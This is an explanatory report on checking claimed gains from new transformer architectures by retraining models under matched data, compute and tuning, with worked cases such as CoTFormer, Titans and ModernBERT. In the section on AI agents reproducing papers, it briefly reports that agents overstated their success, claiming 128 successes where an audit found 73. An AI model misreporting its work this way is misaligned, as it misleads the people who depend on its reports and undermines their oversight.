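# Reproducing published claims about new model architectures under matched data, compute and fine-tuning

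## What an architecture claim says and why it needs a separate test

The architecture of a neural network is its structure: its layers, how they connect and what each of them computes. Nearly all large language models use some version of one architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, and papers have proposed changes to it ever since. Such a paper usually reports that the changed model scores higher than an established one, the baseline. This result alone rarely shows whether the change produced the higher score, because the two models often differ in other ways. One may have been trained on better text, for longer, or after a more thorough search for good settings. Other groups therefore retrain both models under equal conditions, and many reported gains then shrink or vanish.

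### Inside a transformer, and how training works

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward part. Attention carries information from one token to another. For each token, it scores how relevant the earlier tokens are and adds up their contents, weighted by those scores. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, gives the example of "river" and "bank", where attention is how the first word can settle the meaning of the second. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. It holds about two-thirds of the model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide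 for researchers.

Two further parts keep training stable. Normalization rescales the vectors so that their values stay within a workable range, and a residual connection adds each part's output to its input instead of putting the output in the input's place. With x standing for the vectors, one layer of a typical current model computes:

x ← x + Attention(Normalize(x))

x ← x + FeedForward(Normalize(x))

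Most architecture papers propose a change to these two lines, such as computing the relevance scores differently, swapping the function inside the feed-forward part, moving the normalization, or adding a path that skips several layers.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The model predicts the next token across a huge collection of text, and an algorithm called the optimizer repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Fine-tuning is a shorter second stage on text chosen for a purpose, such as questions paired with good answers. Pretraining takes far more computation. Türkoğlu cites OpenAI's figures of 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining GPT-3 and 4.9 for fine-tuning the company's largest models on example answers. Because the architecture must be set before pretraining starts, a fair test usually requires pretraining at least twice.

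Hyperparameters are settings that people choose and training does not change, such as the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text goes into each adjustment). Together with the optimizer, the order of the data and the number format, they make up the recipe, which is every training choice other than the architecture. The seed is the number that starts the random generators used to set the initial parameter values and the data order. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce slightly different models and scores.

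Those scores come in two main kinds, validation loss and benchmark scores. Validation loss measures the average error in predicting text that the model did not train on. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Its exponential is the perplexity. A loss of 2.3 means a perplexity of about 10, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of correct answers on a fixed set of questions, and papers often average it over a dozen such sets.

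### The parts of a claim

The claim "our design beats the baseline by x" leaves out most of what a tester needs to know. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) gives more detail for its claim that Allen-Zhu's Canon layer reduces the pretraining tokens needed by about 30%. At four points in each layer of the model, Canon adds to a token's vector a learned, weighted mix of that token's values and those of the three tokens before it. The baseline is a transformer of the same shape in the style of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Both models have 8 billion parameters and were trained on 1 trillion tokens from Nemotron-CC, a web collection that Nvidia filtered and enriched with rewritten text. The metric is accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The model with Canon layers reached the baseline's final accuracy after roughly 70% of the tokens.

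Each of these six entries can change x. The first involves two changes, because the model with Canon layers also applies its position encoding (the signal for where a token stands in the text) to only a quarter of the usual dimensions. The large runs do not separate the effects of these changes. The choice of metric also matters, since the same two configurations differ by 1.8 points on MMLU but by 0.8 points on an average of 13 benchmarks. The saving is smaller in hours than in tokens. The first implementation of Canon layers slowed each training step by about 13%, so training on 30% fewer tokens saved about 20% of the time (0.7 × 1.13 ≈ 0.79). A later version reduced the slowdown to 2–3% in a test on a 4-billion-parameter model.

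In an earlier study of models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, Allen-Zhu found that the gains from Canon layers were mostly smaller than the variation between seeds. The later runs used at least ten times as many tokens and a better dataset, and it is unknown which change made the gain detectable.

Now suppose that a new architecture adds nothing at all. A paper could still report a gain of six points, as these invented figures show:

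| Run | Architecture | Training text | Tokens | Settings tried | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | baseline | older collection | 100 billion | 1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | baseline | newer collection | 100 billion | 1 | 53.0 |
| 3 | baseline | newer collection | 200 billion | 1 | 54.5 |
| 4 | baseline | newer collection | 200 billion | 20 | 56.0 |
| 5 | new | newer collection | 200 billion | 20 | 56.0 |

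A paper can truthfully report 56.0 against 50.0 by comparing run 5 with a score for run 1 copied from an older publication. Of that 6.0-point difference, 3.0 points came from the newer text and 1.5 each from the doubled token budget and the wider search. The split could differ if the changes were made in another order, since longer training may help more with better text. Only runs 4 and 5 differ in architecture alone, and their scores are equal.

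Allen-Zhu collects average scores on ten benchmarks for models with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. Nvidia's transformer scored 53.2 when trained on the FineWeb-Edu dataset, 57.0 on DCLM and 60.1 on Nemotron-CC. Allen-Zhu's own baseline, trained on Nemotron-CC with the same budget, scored about 62.6, and the version with Canon layers scored about 63.6. Comparing 63.6 with 53.2 would show a gain of 10.4 points, but the new architecture accounts for about one of them.

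The 2.5 points between the two plain transformers are harder to attribute. Allen-Zhu credits careful tuning, which is plausible, but Nvidia's models were not available for a fresh evaluation, so some of the gap may come from differences in how the two groups trained and scored their models. The last point is better supported, because the worst run with Canon layers beat the best plain run on the 13-benchmark average in all four combinations of size and token budget. Still, a single run at 8 billion parameters cost about $100,000, and Allen-Zhu spent the money on trying two learning rates per model rather than repeating any run with a new seed.

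### Rerun, reimplementation, controlled comparison

People use "reproduction" for several different activities, and the official definitions are of limited help. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines reproducing a result as obtaining it with the authors' own materials, and replicating it as obtaining it with independently developed materials. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "replicability" only for studies that each obtain their own data. This report uses three plainer terms instead.

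A rerun repeats an experiment with the original authors' code and data to check whether they produce the published number. Often this check is impossible. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, searched biostatistics for papers whose public code would run and regenerate the printed results. Most candidates failed, leaving two usable papers for each of two tasks. Even when code exists, people who rerun it often have to recover decisions that both paper and code leave implicit. *ReproBridge* (2026) tries to make this easier by recording those decisions for the next group. A successful rerun is good evidence that the authors measured what they reported, but no evidence that the comparison was fair. For example, rerunning the first and last rows of the invented table would reproduce the six points.

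A reimplementation rebuilds the method in new code from its published description. It tests whether the description includes everything that matters and whether the gain survives outside the original code. A reimplementation that copies the original's unequal data or tuning will repeat that fault.

Testing whether the architecture itself causes the gain requires a controlled comparison, in which the new model and the baseline are trained the same way and differ only in architecture. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports such comparisons for 20 modifications.

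Using the same random seed isn't enough to ensure that two models differ only in architecture. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) removed some position-related terms from attention and kept the seed, but the program drew its random numbers in a different order when it built the reduced model. As a result, 53 of the 140 parameter arrays that the two models had in common started from different values. One estimate measured how much the removed terms changed the benefit of a particular data treatment. It went from −0.69 to +0.07, with an interval that included zero, once the common starting values were copied from one model to the other. The reduced model still performed worse overall after this correction.

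Copying cannot settle how to choose hyperparameters. A tester can use the same values for every architecture (a shared recipe) or tune each one with the same search budget (separate tuning), and the two approaches can lead to different conclusions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which addresses the related task of comparing optimizers, treats the tuning procedure as part of the method under test.

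### Why authors' own comparisons favour their method

A study from bioinformatics gives an idea of how much papers can favor the methods they introduce. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) examined pairs of methods for cleaning up one type of genetic measurement. Each pair had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in at least one later paper by researchers who had developed neither. The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the introducing papers, but only 64.3% of 77 comparisons in the later ones. The newer methods did tend to be better, but much less reliably than the introducing papers suggested. The search for papers was not systematic, the person extracting the results knew which papers were which, and a narrow win counted as much as a wide one. It is unclear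 how closely transformer architectures would follow these percentages.

None of this requires dishonesty, as Boulesteix and Eugster (2012) explain in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*. Authors look for a programming error when their own method gives a bad result, but are inclined to accept a bad result from a competitor's method and move on. They may also unknowingly choose poor settings for a rival method they know only slightly. Months of trial and error on a few data sets adapt their own method to those data sets. Selective publication adds to the bias. Boulesteix and Eugster imagine ten teams with the same useless idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, one gets a lucky result, and one adjusts the method until it wins, so readers see only two papers, both in favour.

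Unequal tuning alone can produce gains as large as those papers report. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) studied optimizers, including several whose inventors had reported them to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Many of those reports used a baseline with settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing only the learning rate made that baseline up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about 1.1 times. The study did not compare architectures, but an architecture paper that takes its baseline's settings from earlier work runs the same risk.

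Authors also choose when to stop training. In Allen-Zhu's runs, MMLU accuracy moved by 2 to 3 points from one checkpoint (a saved state of the model) to the next, more than the 1.8 points that Canon layers added at the end. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross, sometimes more than once, while the learning rate falls towards the end of training. A design that leads at an intermediate checkpoint can therefore trail by the end, so a team that stops while its own design is ahead reports a misleading ranking even if its scores are accurate.

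Bias only partly explains why gains shrink when other researchers test a method. Nießl and colleagues took two pairs of methods and evaluated each method with the data sets, competitors and criteria from the other method's paper. Three of the four did worse than in their own papers, mainly because of the data sets. Authors test a method on the kind of problem they know, and it may work less well elsewhere, so a gain that shrinks can be real but limited to some kinds of problem.

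As a remedy, Boulesteix and Eugster propose a neutral comparison, in which comparing methods is the study's main purpose, the authors have no favourite, and the methods, data and criteria are chosen in a reasoned way. Allen-Zhu's study takes care over the baseline but fails the second condition. Outsiders can also bias a test. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* adds that neutral authors should be about equally experienced with every method they compare. A group new to an architecture may have years of practice with the plain transformer, which would make its mistakes more likely to hurt the new design.

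A tester deals with these problems in roughly the following order. First, the tester rebuilds the model and reproduces its published result. Next, the tester trains both designs on the same text, matches their parameters, computation and running time, and chooses hyperparameters for each. The tester then repeats runs with several seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance, and checks attention software, number formats and hardware to rule out causes unrelated to the design. After that, the tester fine-tunes both models and runs benchmarks, repeats the comparison at other sizes and training lengths, and finally considers what it means if the claimed gain doesn't appear.

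## Rebuilding the published model and repeating its own result

When a tester trains a new architecture beside a baseline and finds no gain, either the architecture doesn't help or the tester built it wrongly. Reproducing the published result first, under the paper's original conditions, makes a mistake in the build much less likely. The tester can then change the data, compute budget and tuning, starting from a version that works.

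How close the repeated score has to come depends on why scores differ at all. *ReproBridge* treats a measured score Y as a sum of three terms:

Y = μ + D + ε

Here μ is the average score that faithful runs would give, D is the shift caused by departing from the specified experiment, and ε is random variation between runs. Repetition averages out ε but doesn't change D, so five runs with the wrong learning rate can agree closely and all be wrong. The published score also contains some ε, so an exact match isn't the aim. In this study, five people ran each experiment separately. A published score counted as reproduced if it was no more than about three standard deviations above or below their average, or within 1% if that range was wider.

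The study covered 1,463 results from 36 papers at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The testers, who could use AI coding agents, reproduced 70.3% of the results. For another 12.5%, the code ran to the end but gave a different number. Missing files, incompatible software or bugs prevented the testers from reproducing 12.7%, and limits on computing power or access prevented them from reproducing 4.4%. All 36 papers had public code, and the study had excluded papers that needed too much compute, so the reproduction rate for papers in general is probably lower.

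### When code, data or settings are missing

Missing settings can sometimes be found in the history of the released code. For one of the 36 papers, the released batch size and learning rate did not match the architecture the paper described. Another version of the code in the same repository matched that architecture, and its settings gave results compatible with the published ones.

Sometimes a paper and its code give conflicting values for the same setting. One paper stated a learning rate of 0.0001 while its code used 0.001. *ReproBridge* follows the paper and records the conflict. Following the paper is a sensible default for checking whether its description is complete, but the published number came from whatever the authors ran, so a tester with enough compute should try both values.

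Released code can also run without errors and still give wrong results. One data loader gave all 10,000 validation images the same label, and the model's validation loss was 8.898. Fixing the labels brought the loss down to 2.288, close to the published 2.303. In another case, the paper did not explain how to combine four error scores. An agent reported their sum, 60, but the published figure was their average, 15.

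Every such decision could bias the tester towards the expected answer, so the testers in this study had to choose the number of repetitions and the seeds before looking at any scores. They could not adjust settings to bring the result closer to the published one, or discard a valid run because it disagreed.

### The CoTFormer rerun

*Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (Berni, Vullo and Kavuncu, 2026) describes a University of Southampton rerun of CoTFormer, a model introduced in *CoTFormer* (Mohtashami, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2023). The rerun matched most of its targets and documented why it missed others. An ordinary transformer sends each token's vector through its stack of layers once. CoTFormer sends it through the same stack several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. The block universal transformer, an earlier design, does this too, but CoTFormer also lets attention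 in each pass read the vectors from earlier passes. With 24 layers and five passes, CoTFormer applies 120 layers of computation while storing the parameters of 24.

The original models trained for 40,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens, on a collection of web pages linked from Reddit. The Southampton group adapted the original code to GPUs with less memory by splitting each batch into smaller pieces and adding up the gradients before each parameter update. This kept the batch size at 128 sequences. The table gives perplexities, where lower is better.

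| Model | Published | Southampton | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, 2 passes | 27.55 | 27.53 | −0.02 |
| 12 layers, 3 passes | 27.07 | 27.05 | −0.02 |
| 12 layers, 5 passes | 26.64 | 26.64 | 0.00 |
| 24 layers, 2 passes | 25.28 | 25.28 | 0.00 |
| 24 layers, 3 passes | 24.85 | 24.82 | −0.03 |
| 24 layers, 5 passes | 24.48 | 24.42 | −0.06 |
| As above, first two layers and last layer used only once | 24.51 | 24.64 | +0.13 |
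| As above, with normalization after each pass | 24.11 | 24.13 | +0.02 |
| As above, 60,000 steps | 23.19 | 23.59 | +0.40 |
| Adaptive version, 60,000 steps | 23.83 | 24.06 | +0.23 |

Berni and colleagues call the first six rows an exact reproduction because the differences fall inside their 95% confidence intervals. Those intervals are a poor test. The one around 24.42 runs from 23.84 to 25.01, so a result half a point off would have passed. It comes from a single trained model and reflects how perplexity varies between batches of text. Measuring how much the result would change with another seed requires more than one run per model.

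The original paper gives a better measure of variation between seeds. Its standard error of 0.03 over three runs implies a spread of about 0.05, so a difference of 0.06 is unremarkable and the conclusion still holds. The +0.13 difference is harder to attribute to seed variation, because the published standard error for that model is only 0.01. Three runs give a rough estimate of spread, and 0.13 is only half a percent of the perplexity. Still, using the outer layers only once raised perplexity by 0.03 in the original and 0.22 in the rerun.

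The group attributes the largest mismatch, 0.40, to a change in its learning-rate schedule. It first trained the model for 40,000 steps and later resumed training to reach 60,000. A schedule planned for 40,000 steps has usually brought the learning rate close to its final value by the end, so the group had to continue with a different schedule. This explanation is plausible, but only an uninterrupted run of 60,000 steps would confirm it.

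The adaptive version had a different problem. It lets some tokens stop after fewer passes, and during training it draws random numbers for every batch to decide how many tokens may continue. Restarting a run from a checkpoint therefore requires restoring the state of its random number generators, which the original code did not save. To restore that state across several GPUs, the group replaced NCCL, the software the GPUs use to exchange results, with Gloo, so the adaptive run also differed from the original in its communication software. Such a change normally affects little more than the order in which numbers are added, so it is not obvious that it explains a gap of 0.23, but the group could not rule it out.

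Most of the original claims about perplexity held. More passes lowered it, and normalization after each pass lowered it further. The comparison with other architectures was tested less thoroughly. The curves for the block universal transformer reuse the original paper's figures. The normalized CoTFormer's perplexity of 24.13 is 0.04 lower than the published 24.17 for an ordinary 48-layer transformer, a lead that a change of seed could erase. Berni and colleagues report this lead as 0.29, but that is the gap between two of their own CoTFormers (24.42 and 24.13).

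They trained both looped designs on a puzzle in which the model follows a chain of 32 look-ups through a string of letters. CoTFormer scored 66.2% and the block universal transformer 66.0%, with one seed each, while an ordinary six-layer transformer scored 61.3%. Reusing layers seems to have helped there, but reading the vectors from earlier passes added almost nothing.

Two claims about the adaptive version remain unconfirmed. The first is that it directs computation efficiently to difficult tokens. The rerun reproduced the curve of perplexity against compute, which shows that setting the number of passes for each token individually works better than giving every token the same number. Berni and colleagues object that the original never defines efficiency and compares the model only with a restricted copy of itself. This is a little harsh, since the original also plots an adaptive block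 universal transformer. However, neither comparison shows that the extra passes go to the harder tokens.

The second claim is that the adaptive version would benefit more from longer training. Mohtashami and colleagues supported this with a chart in which the model used its last pass more after 60,000 steps than after 40,000. The script behind the chart put the weights in the wrong order, so it plotted a running minimum over several passes as the last pass. The Southampton group extracted the weights in three ways, including the original one, and each time found that the model used its last pass less than published, though slightly more as training went on. They couldn't tell whether the shortfall came from the original analysis or from their own software change. Either way, heavier use of the last pass shows only that the model spends more compute. Showing a benefit would require comparing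 predictions at equal compute.

### Titans without the original code

For Titans there was no code to rerun. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe a model for very long texts that cuts its input into chunks. Attention works within a chunk, and a small network called the neural memory carries information from earlier chunks. The memory's parameters M keep changing while the model reads:

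S ← ηS − θ∇ℓ

M ← (1 − α)M + S

The loss ℓ measures how badly the memory recalls the item it has just received, so a surprising item produces a large gradient ∇ℓ and a large update. S carries some of that surprise over to the following tokens, α sets how much the memory forgets, η weights past surprise, and θ weights present surprise. The paper said code would be available "soon" and left out some implementation details for simplicity.

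In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) list what they could not determine from the published description of Titans: whether predictions should use all chunks or only the last, how to shorten the output after adding memory to a chunk, whether the main block could be stacked, and how many layers and attention heads to use. Where several readings were plausible, they built and compared them. They then tested their version on predicting masked words in news articles, recommending films and forecasting the temperature of an electrical transformer.

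| Task and measure | Titans | Attention only, in chunks | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words, accuracy | 0.0551 | 0.0539 | 0.0558 (BERT-like model) |
| Masked words, F1 | 0.0431 | 0.0400 | 0.0420 (BERT-like model) |
| Films, mean reciprocal rank | 0.4371 | 0.3418 | 0.4451 (BERT4Rec) |
| Temperature, squared error (lower is better) | 0.4872 (memory only) | – | 0.4925 (iTransformer) |

The clearest result is that memory raised the film-task score from 0.34 to 0.44. The masked-word scores are too low and too close together to rank Titans against its baseline, especially without repeated runs. Di Nepi and colleagues attribute Titans' shortfalls to chunking. Attention cannot directly link tokens across a chunk boundary, and a 512-token text split into 32-token chunks has 15 boundaries. Larger chunks improved the scores but required more computation.

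The forecasting task allows a direct comparison with the original paper, which reported errors of 0.420 for the memory and 0.454 for iTransformer. Both errors are higher in the reimplementation, and the memory's lead shrinks from about 7% to 1%. Because the baseline also did worse, part of the shortfall probably comes from differences in setup. For example, the original placed the memory inside an existing forecasting framework.

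Di Nepi and colleagues also froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from new articles. After 50 passes over the data, the scores had barely changed. This result is only loosely relevant to the original claim, which concerns a memory that updates while reading a single sequence. The texts were also at most 512 tokens long, whereas the claimed advantages extend to sequences of up to two million. Researchers who have to guess at details when reimplementing a model can end up testing a different one, as has happened with altered versions of three other proposals (hyper-connections, attention residuals and Softpick).

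### A scaling factor mistaken for an initialization effect

Even a tester who writes all the code can misread what an experiment changed. In *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, Babariya (2026) removed residual connections from a 10-million-parameter model. In the first implementation, removing the connection around either attention or the feed-forward part raised validation loss from 1.48 to about 3.35. In the second, the loss was 1.60 with only the attention connection kept, close to the intact model's 1.50, but 3.35 with only the feed-forward connection kept.

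Babariya suspected that the initial size of the weights mattered and tried to test this by multiplying the output of each part by a constant between 0.25 and 4. With a factor of 2, the model with only the attention connection seemed to recover, reaching 1.54. But the factor stayed in place throughout training, whereas initialization sets only the starting values. The optimizer, AdamW, adapts its steps to each parameter's recent gradients, and by Babariya's account it compensated for the factor within about 200 steps. The loss curves for all the factors were within 0.002 of each other, so the factor could not explain the recovery, and the study leaves open what did. Babariya rebuilt the test to rescale the weights themselves before training.

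The gap between the two implementations is also unexplained. The second used different attention software, shared parameters between input and output, and evaluated every model on the same fixed validation text instead of fresh random samples. Random samples can hide slow progress, but they are unlikely to account for a gap of 1.75. Babariya's discussion of possible causes doesn't mention that the learning-rate schedules also differed.

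A later repeat on other hardware gave 2.29, 3.35 and 2.13 with three seeds, compared with 1.60 earlier. Eight further seeds under controlled settings then averaged 1.580, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Babariya never found the cause of the bad results. At 124 million parameters, even the intact model's loss was 3.26 in one environment and 4.58 in another after the same number of steps, which suggests that some difference in setup went unrecorded.

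Babariya therefore compares only runs from the same environment, and those results are consistent. At the larger size, all five models with only the attention connection beat all five with only the feed-forward connection, though the intact models beat both. At the smaller size, restricting attention to the current token raised the attention-connection model's loss to 2.49, and letting each layer read one earlier token brought it back to 1.57.

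### How well AI agents reproduce results

AI agents can now do much of this work when the original code is available. *ReproBridge* tested four agents on the 1,029 results that people had already reproduced. With only the released code, success rates ranged from 67.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 89.2% for Claude Opus 5. With repaired code, a working software environment, launch scripts and a guide, they ranged from 90.8% to 94.7%. However, 398 of these results required no training, only the evaluation of a finished model or a similar check.

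*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that uses 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models. The best rate fell to 27% when agents had to train the model themselves, and to 15% when they also had to write the code. Only one of 48 attempts succeeded on the papers with the largest compute budgets, although the agents used just 6% of the computing time available for them. The most common mistake was to rebuild a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents' own reports were also unreliable. They claimed success in 128 of the 400 attempts, while a separate audit found 73 successes. The best agent, however, underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the audit found 27.

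These rates are probably low for late 2026, since the test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. No one checked how many of the papers a person could reproduce on the same machines.

An open challenge provides broader but rougher evidence. In Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, which ran in July and August, participants used coding agents to try to reproduce conference papers, and an automated judge checked the logs. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, counts 266 full reproductions among 2,226 papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

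The test closest to architecture research is *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), which asked agents to reproduce 19 successive improvements to the training of a small GPT-2 model. The best agent recovered about 46% of the human speed-up with detailed hints, and none recovered more than 20% without them. Those agents ran on models such as o3-mini, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that tests repeated on later models show large gains. PaperBench asks agents to rebuild 20 machine learning papers without the authors' code. Its successor, *PaperBenchX* (2026), covers 12 research areas.

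### What to record before comparing anything

Whether a person or an agent does the work, the tester should write down the following before the first comparison run:

- the published number to match, including the dataset, the metric, whether it is a single run or an average, and how large a difference still counts as a match
- the exact version of the code, with every edit and its reason, keeping repairs that affect scores apart from those that only make the code run
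- every gap in the paper and every conflict between paper and code, with the choice made and the results it affects
- the version of the training data, the tokenizer, the order of the data and the fixed text used for validation
- the learning-rate schedule and the planned number of steps, along with the batch size on each GPU and how many pieces make up a full batch
- what a checkpoint saves, including the state of the optimizer, the schedule and the random generators on every GPU
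- the GPU model and the versions of the training, communication and attention software
- the seeds and the number of repetitions
- the script that turns raw output into each reported number, after a check by hand on a small example
- every failed, interrupted or discarded run, and why it doesn't count

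## Matching the pretraining data

Once the rebuilt model works, the tester trains it and the baseline on the same data. Downloading the same collection of text is not enough, because the collection's name only partly determines what a model learns from.

### What "the same data" covers

Two models have matched data when all of the following are the same for both:

- the corpus, meaning the documents themselves
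- the filtering that removed duplicates and poor text
- the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens
- the sequence length, which is the number of tokens the model reads at once
- the order in which the text arrives
- the number of passes over the corpus

Two models trained on the same number of tokens may not have seen the same amount of text. If one tokenizer averages four characters per token and another five, a budget of 1 trillion tokens covers 4 trillion characters for one model and 5 trillion for the other. Their losses aren't comparable either, since longer tokens are usually harder to predict. Some token counts also include padding, the blank positions that fill up the row after a short document. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) reports only real tokens, because padding took up 22.5% of the positions in its English corpus with rows of 512 tokens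 and 35% with rows of 8,192.

The number of passes over the data matters because a model usually learns less from repeated text than from new text. *TabiBERT* (2025) describes a Turkish model with a budget of 1 trillion tokens, or 11.55 passes over a corpus of about 87 billion tokens. The order of the text also matters because many recipes switch to cleaner text near the end of training, while the learning rate falls. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) did this after unfiltered text gave worse results, and they published their training text in the order they used it.

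A model that starts from another model's parameters has also, in effect, learned from that model's data. Experiments with IceBERT, an Icelandic model from 2022, compared starting from existing parameters with training from scratch, but the models also differed in vocabulary, data, size and training length. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) repeated the comparison with models of identical shape. At the middle sizes and above, models that started from existing parameters were not significantly worse on four tasks than models trained from scratch on four times as much Icelandic text.

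### ModernBERT's claim

The main example here concerns encoders, which are transformers in which each token can attend to the text both before and after it. People use them to classify text, find names in it and turn documents into vectors for search. Google's BERT (2018) made them popular. RoBERTa (2019) kept BERT's architecture but trained longer on more data, and Microsoft's DeBERTaV3 (2021) changed both the architecture and the training task.

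*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, a newer design built with parts that had worked well in text-generating models. For example, in two of every three layers, attention covers only a window of 128 tokens. On GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, the smaller ModernBERT scored 88.4 against 88.1 for the smaller DeBERTaV3, while the larger ModernBERT scored 90.4 against 91.4 for its counterpart. The smaller ModernBERT also scored about twice as high on a collection of search tests (41.6 against 20.2) and processed short texts about twice as fast.

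Warner and colleagues describe ModernBERT's training text only as 2 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific papers. They expected ModernBERT to lead in code search because it was the only model compared that had trained on code. Its 0.3-point lead on GLUE could also come from the data.

### The French retest

*ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025) tested this by training a French ModernBERT on the corpus of an existing French DeBERTaV3. The corpus holds 275 billion tokens, including about 265 billion from web pages, 4.7 billion from theses and research papers, and 0.5 billion from Wikipedia. ModernBERT used the same tokenizer, read up to 1,024 tokens at once, and had a training budget of 1 trillion tokens. A third model, of the RoBERTa type, had already been trained on this corpus. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah had helped build both older models, so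 the comparison was not neutral in Boulesteix and Eugster's sense.

The team fine-tuned the models with five seeds per task. The table gives the average scores and their spreads. Its last column is for a second ModernBERT trained on a different, filtered corpus.

| Task and measure | RoBERTa type | DeBERTaV3 | ModernBERT | ModernBERT, filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names, F1 | 91.99 ± 0.96 | 93.40 ± 0.62 | 92.03 ± 0.14 | 91.80 ± 0.47 |
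| Question answering, F1 | 80.39 ± 0.36 | 83.04 ± 0.19 | 81.34 ± 0.35 | 81.11 ± 0.26 |
| Question answering, exact match | 61.35 ± 0.39 | 64.29 ± 0.31 | 61.47 ± 0.46 | 62.07 ± 0.44 |
| Product reviews, accuracy | 95.07 ± 0.11 | 95.63 ± 0.16 | 95.18 ± 0.20 | 95.04 ± 0.09 |
| Paraphrases (PAWS-X), accuracy | 92.00 ± 0.24 | 93.06 ± 0.45 | 92.79 ± 0.22 | 92.55 ± 0.54 |
| Inference (XNLI), accuracy | 81.75 ± 0.62 | 84.82 ± 0.54 | 83.28 ± 0.34 | 83.66 ± 0.67 |
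| Search and similarity (MTEB), average | 51.67 ± 0.57 | 31.15 ± 5.26 | 49.44 ± 1.36 | 49.93 ± 0.60 |

DeBERTaV3 beat ModernBERT on the first five tasks, though its lead on PAWS-X (0.27 points) is smaller than its own spread across seeds. ModernBERT, which sometimes failed to converge during fine-tuning, beat the RoBERTa design on the same five tasks, though some margins are tiny, such as 0.04 points for finding names and 0.11 for reviews. The spreads come from fine-tuning one pretrained model per design several times, so they don't include variation from pretraining.

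Antoun and colleagues first released the study in April 2025 without the search tests in the last row, and DeBERTaV3 led on every task. The version they published in December added those tests, on which the RoBERTa-type model came first and DeBERTaV3 did far worse than both other designs.

ModernBERT took much less GPU time to train than DeBERTaV3. It trained on a trillion tokens in about 1,300 GPU-hours, or 1.3 per billion tokens. DeBERTaV3 took about 2,700 GPU-hours for a stated 275 billion tokens, or 9.8 per billion, which is 7.5 times as much. That ratio may be too high, because *CamemBERT 2.0* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the two older models, lists training steps that imply about 520 billion positions for DeBERTaV3, including padding. On that count, DeBERTaV3 took 5.2 GPU-hours per billion positions, four times ModernBERT's rate.

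Much of the gap comes from software. ModernBERT skipped padding and used FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, while DeBERTaV3 had neither at the time. Shtopko and colleagues have since written fast attention code that works with existing DeBERTa models unchanged. On texts of 4,096 tokens it is 10 times as fast as the standard code, though the gain is probably smaller at the lengths the French models used.

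### Whether the architecture explains the French scores

The French study matched the corpus, filtering and tokenizer, but not the number of passes over the text. Antoun and colleagues report one pass for DeBERTaV3 and three for ModernBERT, though dividing ModernBERT's 1 trillion training tokens by the corpus's 275 billion gives about 3.6. The extra training should have helped ModernBERT, so it can't explain why DeBERTaV3 did better.

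The training objective might. ModernBERT learns by filling in blanks: the training program hides 30% of the tokens, and the model predicts them. DeBERTaV3 learns by replaced-token detection. A small second model fills the blanks with plausible guesses, and the main model then judges, for every token in the text, whether it is the original. The two losses are:

masked words: average of −log p(original token), over the hidden tokens only

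replaced tokens: average of −log p(correct yes-or-no label), over all tokens

One pass over 275 billion tokens gives DeBERTaV3 about 275 billion training labels, while a trillion tokens with 30% hidden gives ModernBERT about 300 billion. The two budgets are almost equal by this count, although each of DeBERTaV3's yes-or-no labels carries much less information than a word that ModernBERT has to predict.

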